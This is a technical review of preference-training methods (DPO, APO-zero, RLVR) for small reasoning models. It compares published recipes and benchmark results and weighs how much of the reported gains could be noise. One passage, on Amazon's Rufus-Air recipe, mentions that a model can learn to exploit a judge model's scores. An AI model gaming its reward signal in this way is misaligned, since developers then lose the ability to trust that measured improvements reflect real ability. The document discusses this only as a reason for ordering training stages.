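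A teacher's solution can also serve as the chosen answer, with the small model's own wrong rollout as the rejected one. The chosen answer is then off-policy and may be very improbable under the small model. It also differs from the rejected answer in both style and correctness, so the model can lower the DPO loss by learning to tell the teacher's writing from its own. Lai and colleagues tested something close to this on their 7-billion-parameter model. Training with steps corrected by GPT-4 raised its MATH score by 0.3 points, compared with 1.0 for steps the model wrote itself. The difference is only about 35 problems, but it is in the expected direction.

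Geng and colleagues got good results using only answers from models other than the one being trained, so off-policy data can work. Both answers in each of their pairs came from the same model family and probably shared much of their style. That similarity may matter more than whether the trained model wrote the answers.

*LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model to write both the chosen and rejected answers for student models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The students answered yes-or-no questions about legal documents. A stronger model first examined the student's mistakes and turned them into general instructions, such as ignoring the time frame when calculating a limitation period. The teacher used an instruction to write a rejected answer containing that mistake, then wrote a chosen answer that corrected it. The researchers kept the chosen answers short, citing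 evidence that small models learn little from imitating very long traces. They also had the student judge whether each answer was correct, and selected the pairs where it was sufficiently more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one.

With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher, SFT and DPO on these data raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 79% to 96% on questions about consumer contracts and from 47% to 85% on questions about privacy policies. The smaller student's accuracy rose from 69% to 84% on contracts and from 30% to 81% on privacy policies. These figures compare the untrained students with students given the full procedure, so they don't separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT on the teacher's answers. On one test of applying statutes, the larger student's accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, but a judge model accepted its reasoning in only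 42% of cases, up from 37%.

Using two teachers of different strength would be simpler, but a student with 8 billion parameters is weaker than almost any model a team would use to write the pairs. Both answers could therefore be far better than the student's own, as in the two Qwen2.5 datasets that made the Tülu model worse. Choosing a rejected answer near the student's level, such as one of its own wrong rollouts or the output of a similar-sized model, would avoid lowering the probability of text it should learn from.

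## Reports on released small reasoning models

Developers who release a small reasoning model sometimes publish its scores after each training stage. These models are trained on far more data than the experiments above used, often on long reasoning traces. Each report is a case study of one recipe that worked, and developers have little reason to publish a stage that failed.

Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, which Xu and colleagues describe, is the most fully documented of these models. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) covers a model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Liquid AI, which builds models for phones and laptops, describes its general-purpose family in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and a reasoning model in a January 2026 post, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*.

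| Model | Parameters | Chosen over rejected | Published effect of the preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 3.8 billion | Correct over incorrect traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1 | Scores on three benchmarks |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Qwen3-32B's traces over Qwen3-0.6B's, plus chat pairs | Gain in following instructions |
| LFM2 | 0.35 to 8.3 billion (the largest uses 1.5 billion per token) | Best over worst answer, according to a jury of models | None |
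| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 1.2 billion | Best answer over a looping or low-rated one | Share of answers that get stuck in a loop |

### Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning

Xu and colleagues collected about 10 million solutions to 1.6 million questions. Where a dataset had no reasoning traces, they used DeepSeek-R1 to generate about eight solutions per question. A program checked the final answers to the mathematics questions, and GPT-4o-mini rechecked those it marked wrong, because such programs sometimes reject correct answers.

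Training had four stages. The first was distillation on all the correct traces, until the score on a validation set stopped rising. The second was distillation on a smaller, harder selection, with one example per sequence so that the model learned where to stop. The third was DPO on questions of high-school level or above, using incorrect traces, which distillation normally discards, as the rejected answers. The fourth was RLVR.

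| After this stage | Learning rate | Maximum tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini, before training | | | 10.0% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| Distillation on all correct traces | 0.00001 | 16,000 | 30.0% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| Distillation on a selection | 0.00001 | 20,000 | 43.3% | 89.3% | 48.3% |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 16,000 | 50.0% | 93.6% | 49.0% |
| RLVR | 0.0000005 | 25,000 | 57.5% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

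DPO ran for one epoch. Xu and colleagues do not state β or the number of pairs, but Microsoft's earlier *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes what appears to be the same recipe without RLVR, which used 60 billion tokens for the first stage, about 200,000 examples for the second, and a large preference dataset of 300,000 pairs for DPO.

The two distillation stages account for 70% to 77% of the total gain on each benchmark, and DPO accounts for 5% to 19%. Xu and colleagues call the DPO stage "Rollout DPO", but the rollouts came from other models, so the data were off-policy. The distillation stages had probably already made such text fairly likely under Phi-4-Mini, which would limit squeezing. The model had also already trained on the correct traces, so most of the new information in the pairs came from the incorrect ones.

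Xu and colleagues also report that DPO raised pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Their plot shows the original, DPO and final models but not the model just before DPO, so the improvement could come from distillation.

Training on either of two small curated datasets, LIMO and S1K, made the original model worse on every benchmark. It scored 6.7% on AIME, 57.8% on MATH-500 and 24.8% on GPQA Diamond after LIMO, and 3.0%, 47.0% and 26.3% after S1K. Both GPQA Diamond scores are about the level of guessing. Xu and colleagues tried these datasets only as a first step. In their recipe, a selected dataset helped after the model had been trained on a large number of traces, but that dataset was about 200 times as large as LIMO or S1K.

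Reinforcement learning needed several changes before it worked. Correct rollouts for the same question ranged from about 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, which destabilized training, and some hard questions took 128 rollouts to produce one correct answer. Xu and colleagues kept questions whose rollouts had similar lengths and dropped those that the model solved more than about half the time. For hard questions, they kept all the correct rollouts and an equal number of wrong ones. GRPO then scores each correct rollout +1 and each wrong one −1, so the update resembles DPO on newly sampled pairs. They also lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first half of training. Training with DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, lowered the model's majority-vote score on AIME.

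Xu and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning is less stable in small models. The shortage of correct rollouts fits this hypothesis, since a weaker model solves fewer hard problems. But they trained only one model size, and long, uneven traces could destabilize training at any size.

### How much of the DPO gain could be noise

On AIME, the gain from 43.3% to 50.0% equals two of the 30 problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between two scores. With one answer per question, it is about

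$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $N$ the number of questions. Taking the average of the scores before and after DPO as $p$ gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain from DPO | Standard error for one run | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, with 93.6% after DPO | 4.3 | 1.25 | 3.4 |
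| MATH-500, with 90.4% after DPO | 1.1 | 1.35 | 0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.7 | 3.55 | 0.2 |

MATH-500 has two rows because the two Microsoft reports give different scores after DPO. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives 90.4% and Xu and colleagues give 93.6%, a difference of 16 problems. The other 11 scores up to that stage are the same. Re-evaluating every stage would almost certainly have changed some of them, so the new figure may come from a correction, a retrained DPO model or an error.

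Whether DPO or RLVR removes more errors depends on which of the two figures is used. With 93.6%, DPO removes 40% of the errors that remained after distillation, and RLVR removes 16% of those left after DPO. With 90.4%, DPO removes 10% and RLVR 44%.

Xu and colleagues report averaging three runs, which reduces only the noise from sampling answers. Wang finds that on MATH-500 the noise from the questions is typically less than half as large as the noise from the answers. Three runs would then reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points or less. By that measure, a gain of 4.3 points is clearly more than noise, but a gain of 1.1 is not.

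The final AIME score of 57.5% cannot be an average of three runs, because that would mean 51.75 correct answers out of 90. It could be an average of four runs, with 69 correct out of 120. The four earlier scores may come from single runs, since each corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30. If they were three-run averages, this would happen by chance only about once in 80 times.

Other studies have measured how much AIME scores vary when only the sampling seed changes. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scores 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 with three seeds, even though each score averages eight answers per problem. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points for scores that average 32 answers per problem. Both results imply a standard deviation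 of roughly 4 to 7 points when each problem is answered only once. The difference between two three-run averages would then have a standard error of 3 to 6 points from sampling alone, so a gain of 6.7 points would be one to two standard errors.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the largest on AIME 2024. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score on AIME's 30 right-or-wrong questions cannot exceed 9.1 points if the answers are sampled independently. They recommend at least ten runs. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which covers a larger related model, warns that even two sets of five runs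 can give different results.

Scores vary with temperature and hardware as well as with the seed. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different hardware moved its AIME score by up to 8 points. They also re-evaluated several 1.5-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, and found that the gains on AIME 2024 were within the variation of the starting model. Gains from SFT held up better across benchmarks. These results make the 7.5-point AIME gain from RLVR in Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning uncertain too.

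Test questions that appear in the training data would remain a problem even with more runs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods for training small reasoning models, cites evidence that AIME 2024 questions appear in pretraining data and that some models can complete half of them from memory. Memorized questions inflate scores both before and after DPO, so they distort the scores themselves more than the gain from DPO. They could still affect the gain if DPO makes a model more likely to produce an answer it has memorized.

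### Anchored preference optimization in SmolLM3

The developers of SmolLM3 replaced the DPO loss with anchored preference optimization (APO). They used a version called APO-zero, whose loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. DPO looks only at the difference between the two rewards, but APO-zero compares each with zero, its value under the reference model.

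The earlier worked pair, with rewards of −0.1 and −0.6, has an APO-zero loss of −0.121, down from 0 at the start of training. This loss can therefore also improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely. If both answers then lose another 50 in log-probability, the rewards fall to −5.1 and −5.6 with β = 0.1. The DPO loss stays at 0.474, but the APO-zero loss rises to −0.002. APO-zero therefore discourages a fall that both answers share, while DPO does not. However, APO-zero does little to reverse a large fall, because at a reward of −5.1 the upward push on the chosen answer is about 41 times weaker than at zero. Long traces reach such rewards after tiny changes per token, as in DPO.

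Before applying APO, SmolLM3's developers trained the model on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning data (four passes over 35 billion) and then ran SFT. For the reasoning mode, they used Qwen3-32B's answers as chosen and those of the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, without checking whether either was correct. This is a form of delta learning, though the chosen answers came from a model far stronger than the one being trained. For the non-reasoning mode, they used Tülu 3's preference data.

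Hugging Face says that APO improved mathematics, science, coding and several other areas, but gives no scores from before and after the stage. Scores on long documents had fallen, so the developers made the released model by averaging the weights of several APO checkpoints and blending that average (90%) with an earlier checkpoint (10%). The published scores, such as 36.7% on AIME 2025 with reasoning, are for this blend.

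Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (October 2025) gives more detail. In one experiment, APO-zero scored 15 to 20 points higher than the SFT model on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a required format. The guide concludes that preference training teaches models to reason better. This gain is weak support for that conclusion, because the prompts for the preference pairs were also about following instructions.

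The experiments on settings are more useful for a team with limited compute:

- The best learning rates were about ten times lower than in SFT. Higher ones hurt the reasoning mode.
- With 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, performance changed little, and small datasets also improved on the SFT model. Above 100,000 pairs, the reasoning mode got somewhat worse. The final run used 169,000.
- Of the values of β between 0.01 and 0.99, 0.1 worked best. Lower values made the model worse than it was after SFT.

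The guide attributes the last result to a low β keeping the model close to the reference, but in the DPO objective a low β lets the model move further away. With that correction, the result fits the Pythia experiments, in which small models drifted far from the reference and lost quality. The decline above 100,000 pairs could also be over-optimization, but the guide does not report how far the models moved from the reference.

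After the release, the developers ran GRPO on SmolLM3's APO checkpoint in non-reasoning mode. The model started writing long reasoning traces anyway, because they earned more reward. With a penalty on answers beyond roughly 2,500 to 3,000 tokens, GRPO nearly doubled the APO model's AIME 2025 score. The released model scores 9.3% in this mode, so if the APO checkpoint scored about the same, the gain is about three problems. Since GRPO was applied after APO, this gain doesn't measure how well GRPO would work in place of APO.

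### The same recipe at 1 billion parameters

In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Shamane Siri applied the SmolLM3 recipe to Llama-3.2-1B on one machine with eight 40 GB GPUs. The scores below are for the reasoning mode.

| After this stage | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning data | 34% | 26% |
| SFT | 37% | 27% |
| APO | 37% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning, several variants | 61–72% | 21–28% |

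APO left GSM8K scores unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning raised them by 24 to 35 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so that gain is far larger than noise would produce. The fall on GPQA Diamond from 27% to 21% means little, because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The comparison does not show that APO is weaker for mathematics, because the preference pairs covered general assistance, while reinforcement learning trained only on mathematics problems with checked answers. Siri also had to shorten the maximum length from about 24,000 tokens to 8,000 to fit the reference model in memory, and remove the longer examples, which would have included many of the reasoning traces. After APO, the instruction-following score in non-reasoning mode rose to 61%, which is consistent with a dataset weighted towards short answers. Reinforcement learning also took more time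 than the other three stages combined.

### LFM2 and a drop in looping

Liquid AI's LFM2 models don't write long reasoning traces, but their preference stage shows how one developer handled answer length. The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes length-normalized versions of DPO and APO-zero, and a way to combine them. The listed β is 5.0, but after division by length it acts on a 500-token answer like an ordinary β of 0.01, which is below the usual 0.1.

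The SFT model wrote five answers for each of about a million conversations. A jury of language models scored these and the existing answers, and the best and worst for each conversation formed a preference pair. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering. Training allowed only 1,024 tokens per example, so this stage provides no evidence about DPO on long reasoning traces.

The report gives scores only for the finished models, after a further stage that merges several checkpoints. Scores after SFT alone would not have fully isolated the effect of preference training either, because the SFT data already contained chosen answers from preference pairs.

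The developers also wrote their own answer-extraction code because small models often fail to put answers in the expected format. Format may still affect the results, since in their tests Qwen3-4B solved 85.6% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 68.5% of the much easier problems in GSM8K.

Liquid AI published measurements of looping, but not accuracy, after each training stage of LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. Reasoning models sometimes loop, meaning they repeat the same text and never reach a conclusion. SFT barely reduced looping, and DPO removed most of it.

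| After this stage | Answers stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Training on reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| SFT | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| RLVR | 0.36% |

To make the pairs, the developers sampled six answers to each prompt from the SFT model. A judge model picked the best one as the chosen answer. If any of the six contained a loop, a looping answer became the rejected one, whatever its rating. Otherwise, the lowest-rated answer was the rejected one. RLVR later added a penalty for repeated phrases.

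The drop from 14.98% to 4.32% is too large to be noise. Liquid AI does not give the number of test answers, but a rate of 0.36% requires at least 274, and even with only 274 the drop would be more than four standard errors.

The method suits DPO well. If every answer has a 15% risk of looping, six answers include at least one loop 62% of the time, so sampling from the model produces plenty of rejected answers. Repeated text is also highly predictable, so these answers are probably likely under the model, which makes squeezing less of a risk. The small model improved a great deal with on-policy pairs and an automatic check, but the check was for repetition, not correctness. Accuracy may also have risen, since an answer that never ends is wrong, but the size of that effect is unknown without scores for each stage. The finished model scores 31.7% on AIME 2025, with a standard deviation of 1.8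 points over five runs.

### What else the same budget could have bought

Scores reported after each training stage show how a model changed during that stage. To find out what DPO contributed, the developers would also have had to train the same SFT model some other way, using the same amount of compute.

More SFT is one alternative to DPO. For Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, the 300,000 preference pairs contain 600,000 traces, and each takes about a third more compute than in SFT because the reference model also has to process it. If the dataset sizes in the earlier Microsoft report apply and the traces are equally long, the DPO stage took about as much compute as four more passes over the 200,000 SFT examples. The second distillation stage had just added 13.3 points on AIME and 6.4 on MATH-500, so further SFT might have helped, or it might have added nothing. Xu and colleagues report no such run.

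Another option is to start RLVR directly after SFT. DPO could make RLVR more effective by raising the share of correct rollouts, or it could just produce gains earlier that RLVR would have produced anyway. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking and Siri's model all went through preference training before reinforcement learning, and none of the reports includes a version that skipped preference training.

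Running DPO with the chosen and rejected traces assigned at random would also be a useful control, because it would show how much of a gain comes from the labels and how much from further training on similar text. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites studies in which a random training signal raised the scores of Qwen models, though not those of Llama or OLMo models.

Hugging Face reproduces a comparison by Qwen3's developers of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from the same starting point, a Qwen3 model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades the smaller model's own answers, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. The comparison does not include DPO.

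## Post-training reports on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

The reports on small models left out two controls: further SFT on the chosen answers, and RLVR without a DPO stage before it. Ai2 ran both on a 7-billion-parameter model while developing Olmo 3. This work and Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 recipe form the most detailed public record of what DPO does in larger models.

Both recipes were meant to produce general assistants. Tülu 3's headline score averages 12 benchmarks, and only two of them test mathematics. Another, AlpacaEval 2, has a language model judge which of two chat answers is better. A setting that raises the average may therefore not improve performance in mathematics.

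### Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool and had each write an answer. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. In some pairs, one answer came from Tülu's own SFT model. They also used GPT-4o's ratings, without an answer key, to form the pairs for mathematics problems. The smaller model trained on 271,409 pairs and the larger one on 334,302.

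| Benchmark | 8B: SFT | 8B: DPO | 8B: RLVR | 70B: SFT | 70B: DPO | 70B: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
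| Average of 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

DPO raised mathematics scores at both sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more on GSM8K, but it also had more errors to correct. DPO cut its errors by 34% and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 27%. On MATH, it cut errors by 15% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger. The biggest gains were on AlpacaEval, which accounts for 43% of the rise in the average score at 8 billion parameters and 54% at 70 billion.

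Lambert and colleagues later applied the recipe to a model with 405 billion parameters. DPO had produced gains at two smaller sizes, but here it lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the score to 67.3.

Two of the paper's data experiments matter for narrow tasks. In the first, adding preference pairs built from generated mathematics problems did not improve mathematics scores and slightly lowered the average, so the final mix left those pairs out. In the second, the number of pairs rose from 64,000 to 383,000 while the 64,000 prompts stayed the same. The average barely changed and GSM8K scores fell slightly, whereas adding new prompts did help. GSM8K's training set is small, so a team that samples many pairs per question may soon stop gaining from them, though pairs labelled by a checker could behave differently from pairs labelled by GPT-4o.

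### Comparisons with PPO and other losses

Lambert and colleagues compared several methods from an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7.

| Method | Settings tried | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint, so they adopted it. However, the comparison was uneven because the winning run lasted one epoch and the only standard DPO run lasted three. With the same learning rate and β as the winning run, length-normalized DPO scored 53.4 after three epochs, 3.9 points lower than after one. That difference is larger than the 2.1 points between the winning run and standard DPO.

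In a later comparison, Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model on one of their preference mixes and ran PPO against it, using the same prompts as for DPO. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times the machine time. They had not tuned the reward model and say that more tuning or compute could have improved PPO. The result is weak evidence about RLVR, which needs no learned reward model and for which they also used PPO.

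### Learning rates and batch sizes

Lambert and colleagues trained both final Tülu 3 models for one epoch with length-normalized DPO, β = 5 and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$ at 8 billion parameters and $2\times10^{-7}$ at 70 billion. They write that they lowered the learning rate and raised the batch size for the larger model, following common practice in SFT, but they list a batch size of 128 for both models in their final settings.

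The best learning rate depended on the preference mix as well as model size. On one mix, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 72.7 with the higher rate and 71.2 with the lower one. But on the final mix, it averaged 71.1 with the higher rate and 74.4 with the lower one.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the SFT and preference data from Olmo 3's chat models, trying at least nine combinations of learning rate and β at each size. The best learning rate for chat quality rose from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then fell as models grew. A line through Tülu 3's two learning rates would not show the initial rise. The ranking of the nine shared combinations could also change sharply between neighbouring sizes, and settings did not carry over reliably to another preference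 dataset.

At 4 billion parameters, the best combination of settings scored 176 Elo points above the SFT model, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons with it. The worst combination scored 295 points below the best, or about 119 below the SFT model. Choosing settings by the lowest validation loss was unreliable, and at 0.6 billion parameters it led to the worst combination for chat.

The best settings also depended on the goal. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ gave the best chat quality, while a rate five times higher gave the best results on a group of seven benchmarks with fixed answers, including GSM8K. The best settings often differed among those seven benchmarks as well. At 0.6 billion parameters, two judge models disagreed about which settings gave the best chat answers, although they agreed closely at every larger size. A task with checkable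 answers avoids this disagreement between judges, but Mahadik and colleagues did not train on long reasoning traces, so their best values are no safer to copy than Tülu 3's.

### DPO as a way to add reasoning ability

Most developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference tuning because they associated it with human preferences. *Olmo 3* presents it as a way to improve reasoning once imitation has stopped helping. Ai2 found that further SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B made its reasoning model worse. Following the delta-learning experiments described earlier, Ai2 kept those traces as the chosen answers and used traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones.

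The pairs had no correctness labels. Ai2 filtered the chosen traces by topic and for mentions of other developers' models, but left the rejected traces unfiltered. Fewer than 10% of the 200,000 prompts were mathematics problems. Experiments on long traces took a lot of compute, so Ai2 first compared prompt mixes using short answers and then generated long traces for the three best mixes.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RLVR | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RLVR |
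|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

These AIME scores average 32 answers per problem, and repeated evaluations typically differ by about half a point. DPO's gains of 2.5 to 5.1 points are therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, and they appear in both exam years at both sizes. They may still be somewhat inflated, because Ai2 chose its learning rates and dataset sizes using the same benchmarks. DPO lowered IFEval scores at both sizes and the MATH score by two points at 7 billion parameters.

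The gains were much larger in the chat versions, which answer without a long reasoning trace. DPO raised AIME 2024 scores from 6.7 to 23.5 at 7 billion parameters and from 12.7 to 35.2 at 32 billion. The larger Olmo model thus scored higher than Qwen3-32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers and scores 27.9 without a reasoning trace. Some of this improvement may come from longer answers. The chosen answers were often longer than the rejected ones, and when Ai2 limited the difference in length in its chat data, scores on AIME and MATH dropped. The 7-billion-parameter chat model had also started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so DPO could have brought out ability it already had.

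In Ai2's early tests on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, using better models to write and judge answers helped only after Ai2 also made the rejected answers worse. Preference data from the older OLMo 2 recipe raised the average score from 51.9 to 55.5. With the better models, the average was 55.4. It rose to 57.4 after Ai2 made sure that weak models contributed answers and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Adding pairs with a chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B raised it to 60.4.

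### More SFT, or RLVR without DPO

To test whether the chosen traces alone could explain the improvement, Ai2 trained a development version of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in two ways. More SFT on the chosen traces lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5 and its AIME 2024 score from 71.0 to 61.0. DPO on the pairs instead raised these scores to 72.9 and 75.7, so the rejected traces clearly mattered. A gentler SFT run might have done less damage, but it would have had to raise the average by 2.6 points to match DPO.

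*Olmo 3* suggests that the chosen traces were weaker than those the student had already trained on. If so, the weakness was in the traces rather than in the model that generated them, Qwen3-32B, which scored 80.3 on AIME 2024, well above the student.

Ai2 also ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from the 7-billion-parameter model, with and without DPO first.

| Training | Average of 10 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
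|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 69.6 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

The model trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR finished with an average score 2.2 points higher than the model that skipped DPO. *Olmo 3* states that RLVR gives greater improvements after DPO, but RLVR raised this average by 1.4 points after DPO and by 1.8 after SFT alone. DPO raised the score from which RLVR started but did not increase the gain from RLVR. On OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that the RLVR data targeted directly, the two models finished with about the same score.

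More RLVR might narrow the remaining gap. When Ai2 extended the 32-billion-parameter model's RLVR run from 750 to 2,300 steps, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the model was still improving. Each combination in the 7-billion-parameter comparison had only one run, so the 2.2-point lead is uncertain.

Given up to 32 attempts per AIME problem, the DPO model solved more problems at least once than the SFT model did, which also supports the claim that DPO added ability. If DPO had only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, this advantage should have shrunk as the number of attempts grew.

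### Where DPO stands in 2026

DPO is still standard in open recipes for general assistants, but many developers of reasoning models leave it out. *WildTrace* (2026), an October paper on detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main methods in current post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a November book on reinforcement learning, says that work on reasoning with checkable rewards often skips preference tuning entirely. Ai2's practice has varied. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists DPO settings for the chat version of a newer 7-billion-parameter model but none for its reasoning version.

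*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's eight-stage recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model. None of the stages is called DPO. SFT is followed by six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, code, instructions and tool use, and then by a stage based on preferences. Chang and colleagues put preferences last because a model can learn to exploit a judge more easily than a checker, and a late stage leaves less time for that. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use the opposite order, with preferences before RLVR. Part of Amazon's reason for putting preferences last does not apply to DPO on fixed pairs, since the model never receives a judge's score for its new answers.

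Some developers use DPO on very small models. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a 1-billion-parameter model, describes one epoch of length-normalized DPO after distillation, followed by alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning. Ai2 had already applied DPO to the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Ai2 used 378,301 preference pairs built for that model's SFT version, more than Tülu 3 used at 70 billion parameters.

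Much less is public about the strongest closed models. Chang and colleagues complain that post-training sections in technical reports often leave out the details another team would need and instead resemble system cards, which describe how a model behaves and performs. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat models, had released that model's post-training data. DPO's spread in open recipes is therefore weak evidence about what frontier developers do. Its absence from an open reasoning recipe is also weak evidence that it fails, because a team may drop a stage just to save work.

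### Which findings carry over

| Finding | Sizes tested | Main measure | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO after SFT improves mathematics | 7, 8, 32 and 70B | Checked answers | Yes, at 7B and 32B |
| DPO helps where SFT on the chosen traces hurts | 7B | Mostly checked answers | Yes |
| DPO before RLVR gives a better final model | 7B, one run each | Mostly checked answers | Yes |
| Weaker rejected answers make better pairs | 7B | Mixed average | No |
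| Length normalization beats standard DPO | One early checkpoint | Mixed average | No |
| DPO matches PPO with a learned reward model | One comparison | Mixed average | No |
| The best learning rate falls as models grow | 8 and 70B; 0.6 to 14B | Mixed average; judged chat | No |

The first finding has the widest support, although the 405-billion-parameter model's lower MATH score is an exception. The closest evidence on long traces below 7 billion parameters comes from Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, whose gains from DPO were mostly within the noise. The two controlled comparisons with SFT and RLVR are the most useful for a small reasoning model, but Ai2 ran them at only one size. Only the learning-rate finding was tested systematically below 4 billion parameters, and in that test the trend reversed at the smallest size.

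There are good reasons to use the recipe unchanged on a small model. It improved mathematics in two model families, with pairs from very different sources. Hugging Face used nearly the same reasoning pairs as Olmo 3 to train the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, and *Limite 1B* follows Tülu 3 in using length-normalized DPO for one epoch. Length normalization also removes one reason to change β for long traces. A team that tunes its own settings on 30 AIME problems may pick a run that scored best by chance, while the published settings at least came from larger searches.

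The strongest objection is that a small dataset gives too few updates. With a batch size of 128, one epoch on Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs is about 1,560 updates, while one epoch on 5,000 pairs is 39. Under Tülu 3's schedule, the learning rate would still be rising from zero for about four of those 39. The same settings would probably leave the model almost unchanged after one epoch on 5,000 pairs. Forty epochs would restore the number of updates, but Tülu 3's scores had already fallen after three epochs on a much larger dataset.

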